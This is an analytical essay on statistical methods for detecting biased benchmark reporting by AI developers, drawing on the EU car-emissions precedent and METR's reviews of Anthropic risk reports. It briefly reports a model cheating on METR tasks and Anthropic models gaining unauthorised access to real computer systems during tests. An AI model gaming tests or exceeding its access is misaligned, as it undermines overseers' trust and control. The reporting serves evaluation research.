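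The scoring rule can also dominate the result of a single evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
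|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust.

Changes to the scaffold, the software around the model, tend to be one-sided. A developer can adapt its scaffold to each new model, while an independent tester has good reason to keep the same one so that it can compare models. If every new scaffold adds half a point to the developer's score, the gap between the two scores grows by 5 points over ten releases. CAISI's low scores on SWE-bench Verified show how much a tester's set-up can shift a score. A developer can also let its model use more computing with each release, which an outsider may not be able to match. If the outsider does match it, the gaps are comparable across releases only if the extra computing helps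 the model equally in both set-ups.

If either the developer or the outside evaluators drop a test, the gap between their scores on it is unknown and can't be counted as zero. Little is lost if both drop a test because scores are close to 100%, since developers had little room to exaggerate on it. It matters more if a developer drops a test on which outsiders found a large gap. Suppose a developer reports five tests, with a gap of 10 points on one and zero on the others. Dropping that one test lowers its average gap from 2 points to zero without any improvement in its reporting.

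### How often methods change

Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected from announcements in 2025, 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Each of these can supply at most one gap, so an analyst has no other gap on the same test to pool it with. Even AIME 2025, the most widely used benchmark, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were new that year. These figures probably overstate the turnover, because a benchmark introduced in December had little time to reappear and the collection leaves out model cards, where developers report further tests.

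Analysts have good reason not to fill a hole in the series with an independent score for the developer's previous model. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three successive generations of four open model families, keeping the questions and procedure constant. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and almost half of the movements were downwards. All 12 models were small and the tests were mostly simplified versions, so the exact figure may not apply to leading models. But a gap between a new model's reported score and its predecessor's independent score would consist mostly of real differences between the two models.

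Two parties can also test different things under the same model name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Six publish comparisons of safety results between versions, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. Companies can also change a model's instructions or safety filters without changing the model itself. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a company tests one model and sells another, though none of this shows that any company does. Testers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version, which all nine companies offer in some form.

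Developers also change their testing plans without always disclosing it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether each developer's account of the revision mentioned the changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that accepts an account naming the type of commitment but not how it changed. Zhu used an AI system for the first round of coding and had no independent human coder, so the percentages are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. They also concern promises about testing, and the rate for benchmark methods could be quite different.

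Silent changes are hard to detect from the gaps alone. Suppose a change shifts the gap by 3 points halfway through twenty releases and s is 2.7. The difference between the average gaps in the two halves has a standard error of 1.2 points. A two-sided test would detect the shift 70% of the time if the analyst knew the date of the change. An analyst who has to check every possible date needs a stricter threshold and will miss the shift more often.

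### Twenty releases with one change

If the method never changes, the average of twenty gaps with s = 2.7 has a standard error of 2.7/√20, or 0.60. Now suppose the tester replaces its software after the tenth release, and the new software shifts every later gap by the same unknown offset. The analyst expects this offset to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

The average of the first ten gaps has a variance of 7.29/10, or 0.73. The average of the last ten has the same chance error plus the uncertainty of the offset, so its variance is 0.73 + 9 = 9.73. Weighting each average by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 1.37 and 0.10, so the last ten gaps provide only 7% of the information. The weights sum to 1.47, so the standard error of the pooled estimate is 1/√1.47, or 0.82.

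Waiting for more releases hardly helps, because they reduce the chance error but leave the offset as uncertain as before. No matter how many releases follow the change, together they provide at most 7.29/9, or about 0.8, of the information from one release tested with the old software.

A bridge test estimates the offset directly by running the old and new software on the same five models and averaging the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, including chance error, their average has a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.9. The variance of the later half falls to 0.73 + 0.81 = 1.54, and the standard error of the pooled estimate falls to 0.70. The most information the later releases can contribute, however many there are, rises from the equivalent of 0.8 releases without an offset to nine.

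| Treatment of the last ten releases | Their share of the information | Standard error | Smallest bias detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method change | 50% | 0.60 | 1.5 points |
| Change with a bridge test on five models | 32% | 0.70 | 1.7 points |
| Change with an unknown offset | 7% | 0.82 | 2.0 points |
| Left out | 0% | 0.85 | 2.1 points |

Ignoring the change is worse than leaving out the later releases. An analyst who averages all twenty gaps without adjusting for it will report a standard error of 0.60, but half of the offset remains in the average, so the true standard error is 1.62. A one-sided test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then flag an honest developer as biased 27% of the time.

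These calculations estimate the bias as the old software would measure it. If the new software is better, the analyst can make it the standard instead, and the first ten releases are then the ones that carry 7% of the weight. It would be wise to choose the standard before comparing the two averages.

### Errors over a chain of changes

When the test method changes several times, the analyst has to link the oldest results to the newest through every method in between. The table shows the standard error for twenty releases when the changes are evenly spaced and the estimate refers to the newest method.

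| Number of changes | Standard error without bridge tests | With a bridge test at each change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 1.43 |

If the test method changes at every release and no bridge tests are run, twenty releases provide about as much evidence as one and a half. The calculation is the same as for a developer whose bias drifts, because in both cases each step back from the present adds uncertainty.

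If the errors of the bridge tests are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links. Nine links with an error of 0.9 points each give a total error of 2.7 points, as much as the chance error in a single gap. Errors in the same direction add up much faster. If new software helps new models most and the tester always runs its bridge tests on old ones, each link might be off by half a point, and nine links would be off by a total of 4.5 points.

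A tester can avoid the chain by keeping the original software working and comparing each new method with it directly. The error then stays at 0.9 points however many times the method changes. This works only while the original test can still distinguish between models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation, meaning scores too close to the maximum to separate the models, in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

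### Linking old results to new ones

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate series for each method. This assumes that each method stays the same within its series, but nothing about how the methods are related. Each series has fewer releases, so it has less statistical power. Separate series can still support each other. For example, if a developer's average gap is 2 points under two unrelated set-ups, an offset in one can't fully explain it.

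Bridge tests recover some of the lost power if the difference between the methods is about the same for the bridge models as for the releases the analyst wants to correct. Jiang's comparison scored recorded runs twice, which removes run-to-run error, but this assumption still failed. The new code lowered π0's cost by 5.3 units and raised SmolVLA's by 11.4, so no single correction would work for both. Scaffolds also matter more for weak models than for strong ones. Testers should therefore choose bridge models that cover the range of abilities in the series, and choose them before seeing any differences.

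If old models are no longer available, running the old method on new models serves the same purpose. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

Examination boards use test equating to compare scores from exams of different difficulty. Linear equating, its simplest form, matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the same group of models averages 70% on the old test with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 50% on the new test with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 65% on the new test is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to 80% on the old one. Converting the gap between the developer's score and the tester's requires only the ratio of the standard deviations,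 because the difference in averages shifts both scores equally. A gap of 3 points on the new test therefore corresponds to 2 points on the old. The method assumes that the two tests measure the same ability, so it would make little sense to equate a chemistry test with a programming test, even if the same models took both.

Item response models apply the same idea to individual questions. The basic version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

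P = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

If two versions of a test share some questions, the analyst can hold the difficulty of those questions constant and place all the models on one scale of ability, θ. This scale also accounts for the compression of scores near 100%. On questions of equal difficulty, a rise from 96% to 97% is as large a step in θ as a rise from 70% to about 76%, so exaggerating a score by 1 point near the ceiling overstates ability much more than exaggerating it by 1 point near 70%.

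*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses an item response model, with question difficulties held constant from one half-year to the next, to measure the abilities of successive AI models. It then tests whether other AI models can predict those abilities from the way a model solves easy questions. The best method's prediction error was about a fifth of a simple baseline's, but methods calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. That error came from the predictions, not the item response model, but item response models have a similar weakness. They assume that questions have the same order of difficulty for every AI model, and a new way of training can change which questions are hard. The analyst also needs each AI model's answers to individual questions, which developers rarely publish.

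Another approach is to discount old data. In one version, called a power prior, the analyst chooses a number between 0 and 1 and counts each old release as that fraction of a new one. With a fraction of one half, ten old releases and ten new ones count as fifteen new ones, and the standard error is 0.70. For ten old releases, this is equivalent to assuming that the offset between the methods is typically only 0.85 points, so it is less cautious than it looks. With a typical offset of 3 points, the right fraction would be about 0.07.

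The old gaps may also all be wrong by the same amount, and a fixed discount doesn't account for this because it only treats them as noisier than the new ones. At a discount of one half, a hundred old releases count as fifty new ones, although an unknown offset of 3 points would make them worth less than one. Discounting is suitable when methods change slightly and often, with no identifiable break. After a known change, it is better to include the offset explicitly in the statistical model.

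### E-values after a method change

A sequential test with e-values can continue through a method change because its guarantee requires only that each new bet is fair given everything that has happened before. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend e-values for clinical trials that change their sample size or add and drop treatments along the way, provided each bet depends only on past data. An analyst of AI releases may likewise switch to a new test after seeing ten gaps, as long as the choice of test, the size of the bet and the assumed s are settled before the eleventh gap is known. The guarantee also fails if the new s is too small.

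The meaning of the result can also change, even if the calculation is valid. The test's null hypothesis is that the average gap was within the tolerance at each release, under whatever method the two parties were using. Suppose an honest developer has an average gap of zero until new software lowers the tester's scores by 3 points. The null hypothesis is now false, so rejecting it would be correct, even though the developer did nothing to cause the gap. If someone then starts betting on a 2-point bias, with a half-point tolerance, and every gap is exactly 3 points, the money passes $20 at the ninth release.

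One way to preserve the original meaning is to widen the tolerance after the change. In the twenty-release example, a half-point tolerance would have to grow to 5.4 points to cover 95% of the possible offsets, which is too wide to detect ordinary biases. Once the bridge test is done and the estimated difference is subtracted from the gaps, a tolerance of 2.0 points would be enough. In either case, the offset still has a 5% chance of lying outside the tolerance, so the overall false-positive rate could be as high as 10%.

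Only the analyst is free to change methods. A developer usually knows its own score before it decides which test or setting to report, so its choice can depend on the result the analyst is about to bet on. Such a choice can push the expected payout above $1. Choosing a method for its flattering result is one of the forms of reporting bias that the bias test is meant to detect, so the higher payout is not a defect in the test.

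### When the timing of a change is evidence

A developer that changes its methods for good scientific reasons should be about as likely to do so after good results as after bad ones. Suppose a quarter of a developer's releases would have had disappointing scores under the old method, and the developer changes its method five times. If the changes are unrelated to the scores, there is only a 1.6% chance that four or more of the five will coincide with disappointing scores.

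An analyst can also bet on whether method changes coincide with disappointing scores. Someone who expects half of them to coincide would receive $2 per dollar for each change that does and 67 cents for each that doesn't. Four coincidences in five changes would turn $1 into $10.67, which is suggestive but short of the $20 threshold. The analyst needs to place the bet before knowing the pattern. Somebody also needs to run the old method on the new models, because otherwise nobody outside the company knows which scores would have been disappointing.

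Such a pattern can arise without any intent to mislead. A developer with a bad score looks for faults in the test, as a tester does when its score disagrees with the developer's, and often finds real ones. But if the developer never looks as hard after a good score, it will remove only the errors that lower its scores, which is still reporting bias. Other patterns are weaker evidence of bias. Developers naturally replace a test when scores approach 100%, for example, and a change that a developer announces before training a model can't be a response to that model's score.

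A developer's failure to mention a change can also be informative. In Zhu's study, three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the developers' accounts did not identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu discusses two possible mechanisms. If staff lose track of changes in a large organisation, the omissions should be uneven but not favour either direction. If companies maintain a public image that differs from what they do, unfavourable changes should be less visible. The difference fits the second mechanism better, and it appeared in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could compare weakenings with strengthenings. It is still weak evidence about any one developer, since the person who writes a list of changes may notice additions more easily than deletions.

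### Official and real-world CO2 figures for cars

Europe's car industry offers a precedent that goes back to 2001. Every new car has an official carbon dioxide emissions figure from a laboratory test, and low figures help manufacturers meet legal limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares these figures with emissions on the road. Much of its data comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel and mileage. The gap is the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official figure. Some gap is inevitable because a laboratory can't reproduce ordinary driving, so the size of the gap doesn't measure dishonesty.

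*From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources with data on about 1.3 million cars. The average gap between official and real-world fuel consumption rose from 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for those from 2017. An earlier edition had found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but Tietge and colleagues assumed that any such bias was constant and so did not affect the trend. An analyst who tracks AI developers with a single independent tester also has to assume that the tester's bias stays constant across releases.

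From September 2017, the European Union gradually replaced its old laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), with a more realistic one, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The change affected only the official figures. According to Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, the average gap between official and real-world CO2 values for cars registered in 2018 was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. Joining the two series without a correction would have shown the gap falling by 22 percentage points in one year, even though the cars had not improved.

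The 2018 cars serve as a bridge test. Dividing 1.30 by 1.08 gives 1.20, so official emissions were about 20% higher under the new test. The European Commission's research centre reports a similar factor, 1.21. Drivers' records show a gap of roughly 12% for cars from 2023. Using the factor of 1.21, that corresponds to about 36% under the old test, almost as high as the 2016 peak of 37%. The new test made the official figures more realistic, but the gap has been growing again from a lower start. This comparison assumes that the 2018 factor also holds for newer cars.

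A small bridge sample can mislead. The ICCT's first estimate of the WLTP gap, made in 2020 from about 500 cars, was 14% for 2018 cars. An earlier report also called *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) used many more cars and found a gap of 7.7%. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance error with 500 cars is less than 1 point, so the first sample was probably unrepresentative. Bridge tests on a handful of convenient AI models could go wrong in the same way.

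The ICCT has also changed its own method of calculation:

| Cars and laboratory test | Gap in the 2024 report | Gap in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, NEDC | 32.7% | 30% |
| 2018, WLTP | 7.7% | About 8% |
| 2022, WLTP | 14.1% | 11–12% |

The later report assumes 2–3% less carbon dioxide per litre of fuel. That change alone would lower the first figure to about 30% and the third to 11–12%, which matches the revised results. It would also lower the second to about 5%, but that figure barely moved, so some other change, perhaps the new rules for excluding implausible records, must have offset the drop. As a result, the estimated growth of the gap between 2018 and 2022 shrank from 6.4 points to 3 or 4. When an analyst revises a method, recalculating the whole series is therefore safer than subtracting a constant from the old results.

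The real-world data are now changing too. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from nearly 8 million of them. For cars without a plug, the meters show a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023, which is 5–7 points above the figures from drivers' records. Both sources, however, show a rise of about 1.5 points over the period. The report says the reasons for the difference remain unclear but considers company cars a likely factor. Their gaps have been about 8 points larger than those of private cars, they make up around 60% of new registrations, and few of their drivers use the website. This would account for nearly 5 points of the difference.

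The EU's environment agency published the newest meter readings on 3 September, covering cars registered in 2024 (EEA, 2026). Using drivers' records, Díaz and colleagues found that the gap between road and official test results stopped growing that year for cars without a plug. But T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, reports in its statement *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that plug-in hybrids emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official test.

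A plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure depends on an assumption about how much of its driving is electric. The EU plans to make that assumption more realistic in 2027, though T&E says the manufacturers' association wants the change cancelled. If it goes ahead, official emissions will rise and the gap between official and real-world emissions will shrink, even if the cars and their drivers stay the same. Because the change is to a formula, anyone with the laboratory results for both electric and engine driving could apply both versions to the same cars and calculate exactly how much the official figures shift.

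## From a pooled signal to a finding about a developer

Suppose an analyst has corrected for every change of method and the pooled gap is still above the tolerance. Several claims could follow, and some need much more evidence than others.

### Four claims

| Claim | Pooled result that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer is biased | An average of the developers' e-values above 20 | Which developer, and how many |
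| The industry is biased on average | A random-effects average whose interval lies above the tolerance | Whether many companies exaggerate or only a few |
| A particular developer is biased | That developer's own gaps, with a threshold that allows for the number of developers tested | Whether the bias is deliberate |
| That developer misreports on purpose | None | – |

A biased industry average implies that at least one developer is biased, but the reverse is not true, because one company's exaggeration may hardly move an average across eleven companies.

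An analyst can support a claim about one developer even if the industry as a whole is unbiased, but needs enough of that developer's own gaps and some way to rule out the tester as their cause. Comparing those gaps with other developers' gaps from the same tester removes any steady offset in the tester's scores. It also removes any exaggeration that all the developers share, so the comparison can show only that this developer's scores are more flattering than its competitors'. To show that they are too high in absolute terms, the analyst needs a second tester or a test with the developer's exact settings.

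No pooled result can establish intent, because careless and dishonest reporting can produce the same gaps. A developer may publish the best of five runs to mislead buyers, or because an engineer once wrote a script that keeps the highest score. To establish intent, an investigator would need records showing that people at the company knew about the lower scores and expected readers to take the published one for an ordinary result. Ignorance becomes a poor explanation if outsiders explain the problem to the company and its next five releases have the same gap, although the company may sincerely disagree about what a fair test is.

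### Testing eleven developers at once

If eleven honest developers are each tested independently at a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag is 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises each developer's e-value threshold from 20 to 220. The chance of any false flag is then at most 5%, but a biased developer's e-value typically needs about 1.8 times as many releases to reach the threshold.

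A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of honest developers among those the test flags. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a procedure for this called e-BH, which adapts a 1995 method by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. The analyst ranks the K developers from the largest e-value to the smallest and compares the e-value at rank k with

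K / (αk)

The procedure finds the last rank whose e-value reaches this threshold and flags every developer down to that rank. With eleven developers and α at 5%, the threshold is 220 divided by the rank.

| Rank | E-value | Threshold | Reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 220 | No |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | Yes |
| 3 | 80 | 73 | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 55 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 44 | No |
| 6 to 11 | Below 2 | 37 to 20 | No |

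The third-ranked developer is the last in the ranking to reach its threshold, so e-BH flags the top three developers, including the first, which missed its own threshold. The Bonferroni correction would flag no developers, and a plain threshold of 20 would flag four.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that the procedure works. If e-BH flags R developers, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so each one's share of the list, 1/R, is at most α/K times its e-value. The honest developers' combined share of the list is therefore at most α/K times the sum of all honest developers' e-values. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so if K₀ developers are honest, the false discovery rate is at most αK₀/K. With α = 0.05 and eight honest developers out of eleven, this bound is 3.6%.

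The proof doesn't assume that the e-values are independent, which is useful when one tester checks every company with the same questions and software. Wang and Ramdas give the example of a search for skilful traders, whose results all depend on the same market. However, a steady offset in the tester's scores can raise the expected e-values of honest developers above 1, and the guarantee then fails. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) uses a looser condition, under which the honest developers' expected e-values only have to add up to K or less. One company's expected e-value can then exceed 1 if the others are low enough, but this helps little when an offset inflates them all.

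The company in third place can reasonably complain that its e-value of 80 would not have been enough if its two competitors had looked honest. The 5% rate also describes the average share of errors on such lists, so it doesn't give the probability that this particular company is honest. The e-BH procedure is therefore a good way to decide whom to investigate, but a threshold of 220 is fairer for naming a company in public.

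### Funnel plots and ordinary variation

Health researchers often use funnel plots to compare hospitals. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* credits David Spiegelhalter with the pioneering paper, published in 2005. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists four components of a funnel plot: an indicator, a target, a measure of precision and control limits. For AI developers, the indicator could be the average gap, plotted against the number of checked releases, and the target could be zero or the industry average. An institution with nothing unusual about it typically has a 5% chance of falling outside the inner control limits and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the outer ones. The limits narrow as releases accumulate, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

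Institutions also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with misconduct. Spiegelhalter's random-effects method, which *Variation in diagnostic test requests and outcomes* applied to British general practices, allows for these differences. If η is the standard deviation of developers' true average gaps, the inner limits become

target ± 1.96 √(s²/k + η²)

The table gives the distance of the limits from the target, in points, for s = 2.7.

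| Checked releases | Inner limits | Outer limits | Inner limits, η = 1.5 | Outer limits, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The allowance matters most for developers with long records, because their chance error is small. It can greatly change the conclusions. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* plotted results for 41 hospitals that treat heart attacks and related conditions. Several hospitals were outside the limits without an allowance, but only two were outside once it was added, one doing worse than expected and the other better.

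*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that statistical corrections of this kind should be a last resort, after analysts have looked for whatever explains the extra variation. For example, if some AI developers have large gaps because they report mostly agent tests, comparing developers on the same kind of test is better than widening the limits for everyone.

Widening the limits can also hide exaggeration. Suppose five of eleven developers exaggerate by 4 points, the other six are accurate, and every developer has 16 checked releases. The industry average is 1.8 points and η is about 2, so the upper inner limit is 6.0 points and the plot will almost never flag any of the five. With a target of zero and no allowance, the limit would be 1.3 points and the plot would flag all five. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* raises the same concern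 about Dutch intensive care units, where real differences may remain between units inside the widened limits. An analyst could instead estimate ordinary variation from pairs of independent tests of the same model, although few such pairs exist.

Funnel plots have the same problem with multiple comparisons as other tests. In *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots*, 10 of 176 hospitals were outside the 95% limits for 2009–2014, and chance alone would put about nine there. Seven were outside the 99.8% limits, where chance would put fewer than one, so those results are much harder to attribute to chance. Three of the outliers for 2015–2018 had also been outliers in 2009–2014. Chance would rarely produce that many repeats, so checking new data was informative.

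### How often a flag is right

The probability that a flagged developer is biased depends on how common bias is and on the test's power. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are biased and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. With 80% power, it flags 16 of the biased developers and 4 of the 80 honest ones, so 80% of the flags are right. With 20% power, it flags 4 biased developers and 4 honest ones, so only half the flags are right. Power this low is realistic, since four releases with s at 2.7 have 20% power against a bias of 1.1 points.

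If only one developer in twenty is biased, fewer than half the flags are right even with 80% power. Nobody knows the true proportion. A flag also discards information, since e-values of 21 and 2,000 both produce the same flag.

When power is low, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a developer is unbiased. In the example with 20% power, 16 of the 92 unflagged developers (17%) are biased, barely below the 20% an observer would have assumed without any test. With 80% power, that share falls to 5%.

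An upper limit on the bias is more useful than the statement that a test found nothing. In a single planned analysis, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the average gap plus 1.645 s/√k. Suppose two developers both have an average gap of half a point, one over four releases and the other over 40. A test flags neither, but the upper limits are 2.7 points for the first and 1.2 for the second. (An analyst who recalculates the limit after every release needs a larger multiplier.)

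A regulator or large customer could use such a limit as a standard, for example by trusting a developer's scores only once the upper limit is below 2 points. An honest developer would need 12 checked releases for an 80% chance of passing. The standard would give honest developers a reason to make their scores easy to check, whereas under a test used only to detect bias, they benefit when outsiders have little data.

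### Thresholds for different actions

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that a developer is biased, C the cost of acting against an honest developer and L the cost of failing to act against a biased one. Acting is better on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

The table applies this rule to three actions, with illustrative costs. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of bias must increase, assuming that one developer in five is biased. An e-value can serve as this factor when the null hypothesis is a single exact claim.

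| Action | C : L | Probability of bias needed | Increase in the odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for settings and run records | 1 : 9 | 10% | None |
| Order a fresh test | 1 : 1 | 50% | 4 times |
| Accuse the developer in public | 99 : 1 | 99% | 396 times |

With these costs, the probability of bias is high enough to justify asking for data before anyone has measured a gap. Asking every developer routinely would therefore make sense, and it would also keep the request from looking like an accusation.

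Such requests can reveal problems that nobody suspected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

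The main argument for raising alarms early, on weak evidence, is that strong evidence of a small bias can take years to collect, and by then most users will have moved to other models. But a developer with good records may be able to explain a suspicious gap within days.

The main argument against them is the number of false alarms. Up to a quarter of honest developers, or nearly three out of eleven, will eventually reach an e-value of 4. If a request for data leaks, the public may treat it as a finding of guilt. Developers could also avoid alarms by publishing fewer scores that outsiders can check, and independent testers who depend on a company's cooperation may lose their access.

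Testing new releases after each weak alarm reduces false positives. If the analyst orders a fresh test at an e-value of 4 and uses only the new data at a 5% false-positive rate, an honest developer has at most a 1.25% chance of failing both stages. For eleven honest developers, the chance of at least one such failure is at most 13%, compared with 43% for the single-stage tests. It also lowers power. If each stage detects a bias 80% of the time, both detect it only 64% of the time. With this second test, weak alarms are probably worthwhile if they remain private, but users will continue to rely on a doubtful score until that test is finished.

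### Many shallow checks or one deep one

A shallow check compares a published score with an independent one, or runs a quick set of tests on a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks weren't enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A check based on the developer's own scores will share any bias in them.

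A deep check examines how the developer produced its results, using internal records and interviews with staff. If a developer adds a point to every score, an auditor with complete records could find this in a single release, whereas outsiders comparing scores might need 46 releases. But if the developer exaggerates in only 30% of releases, an audit of one randomly chosen release will miss the problem at least 70% of the time. Auditing five randomly chosen releases could find it up to 83% of the time. It would be sensible to use shallow checks to choose some releases for audit and to choose others at random, so that a developer with unremarkable gaps could not expect to escape an audit.

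Deep checks can also find errors that don't affect benchmark scores. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative. METR judged the evidence inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was therefore probably right, even though its report made the case look stronger than it was.

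The drawback is the staff time required. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team of that size could finish about four such assessments a year, so each of eleven developers would get one about every three years. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). However, it still depends on developers for access.

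### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which AI models pursue aims their developers did not intend. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples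 missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed with the overall rating.

This is relevant evidence about Anthropic's reporting, but an analyst can't easily add it to a pooled series. The review contains no gap g or standard error, and outsiders can't check how serious the withheld examples are. METR's reviews of Anthropic also differ in subject and access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. For both reviews, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and other materials, whereas the review of the August report relied on that report alone. Averaging the verdicts would combine answers to different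 questions.

Selection could also bias the pooled evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. If developers vetoed critical reviews, the published series would look too favourable.

A simple measure to pool across reviews could be whether the withheld material makes the developer look better or worse than the public version. The October review is one case of "worse", and there may be a second. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private report also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of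 the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Comparing only the numbers would have shown almost no gap, since 1.97 is below 2, but the public version showed less of the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

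If withheld material were equally likely to look better or worse, both of two cases would look worse 25% of the time, and all of five cases about 3% of the time. Two cases are therefore weak evidence, especially since both attracted attention because of what the withheld material contained. Even a long run of such cases would not show that a developer intended to mislead. Anthropic told METR that the redactions in its November assessment were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Evidence of rapid progress is the kind of information a company would keep from competitors, and withholding it also makes the public version more reassuring.
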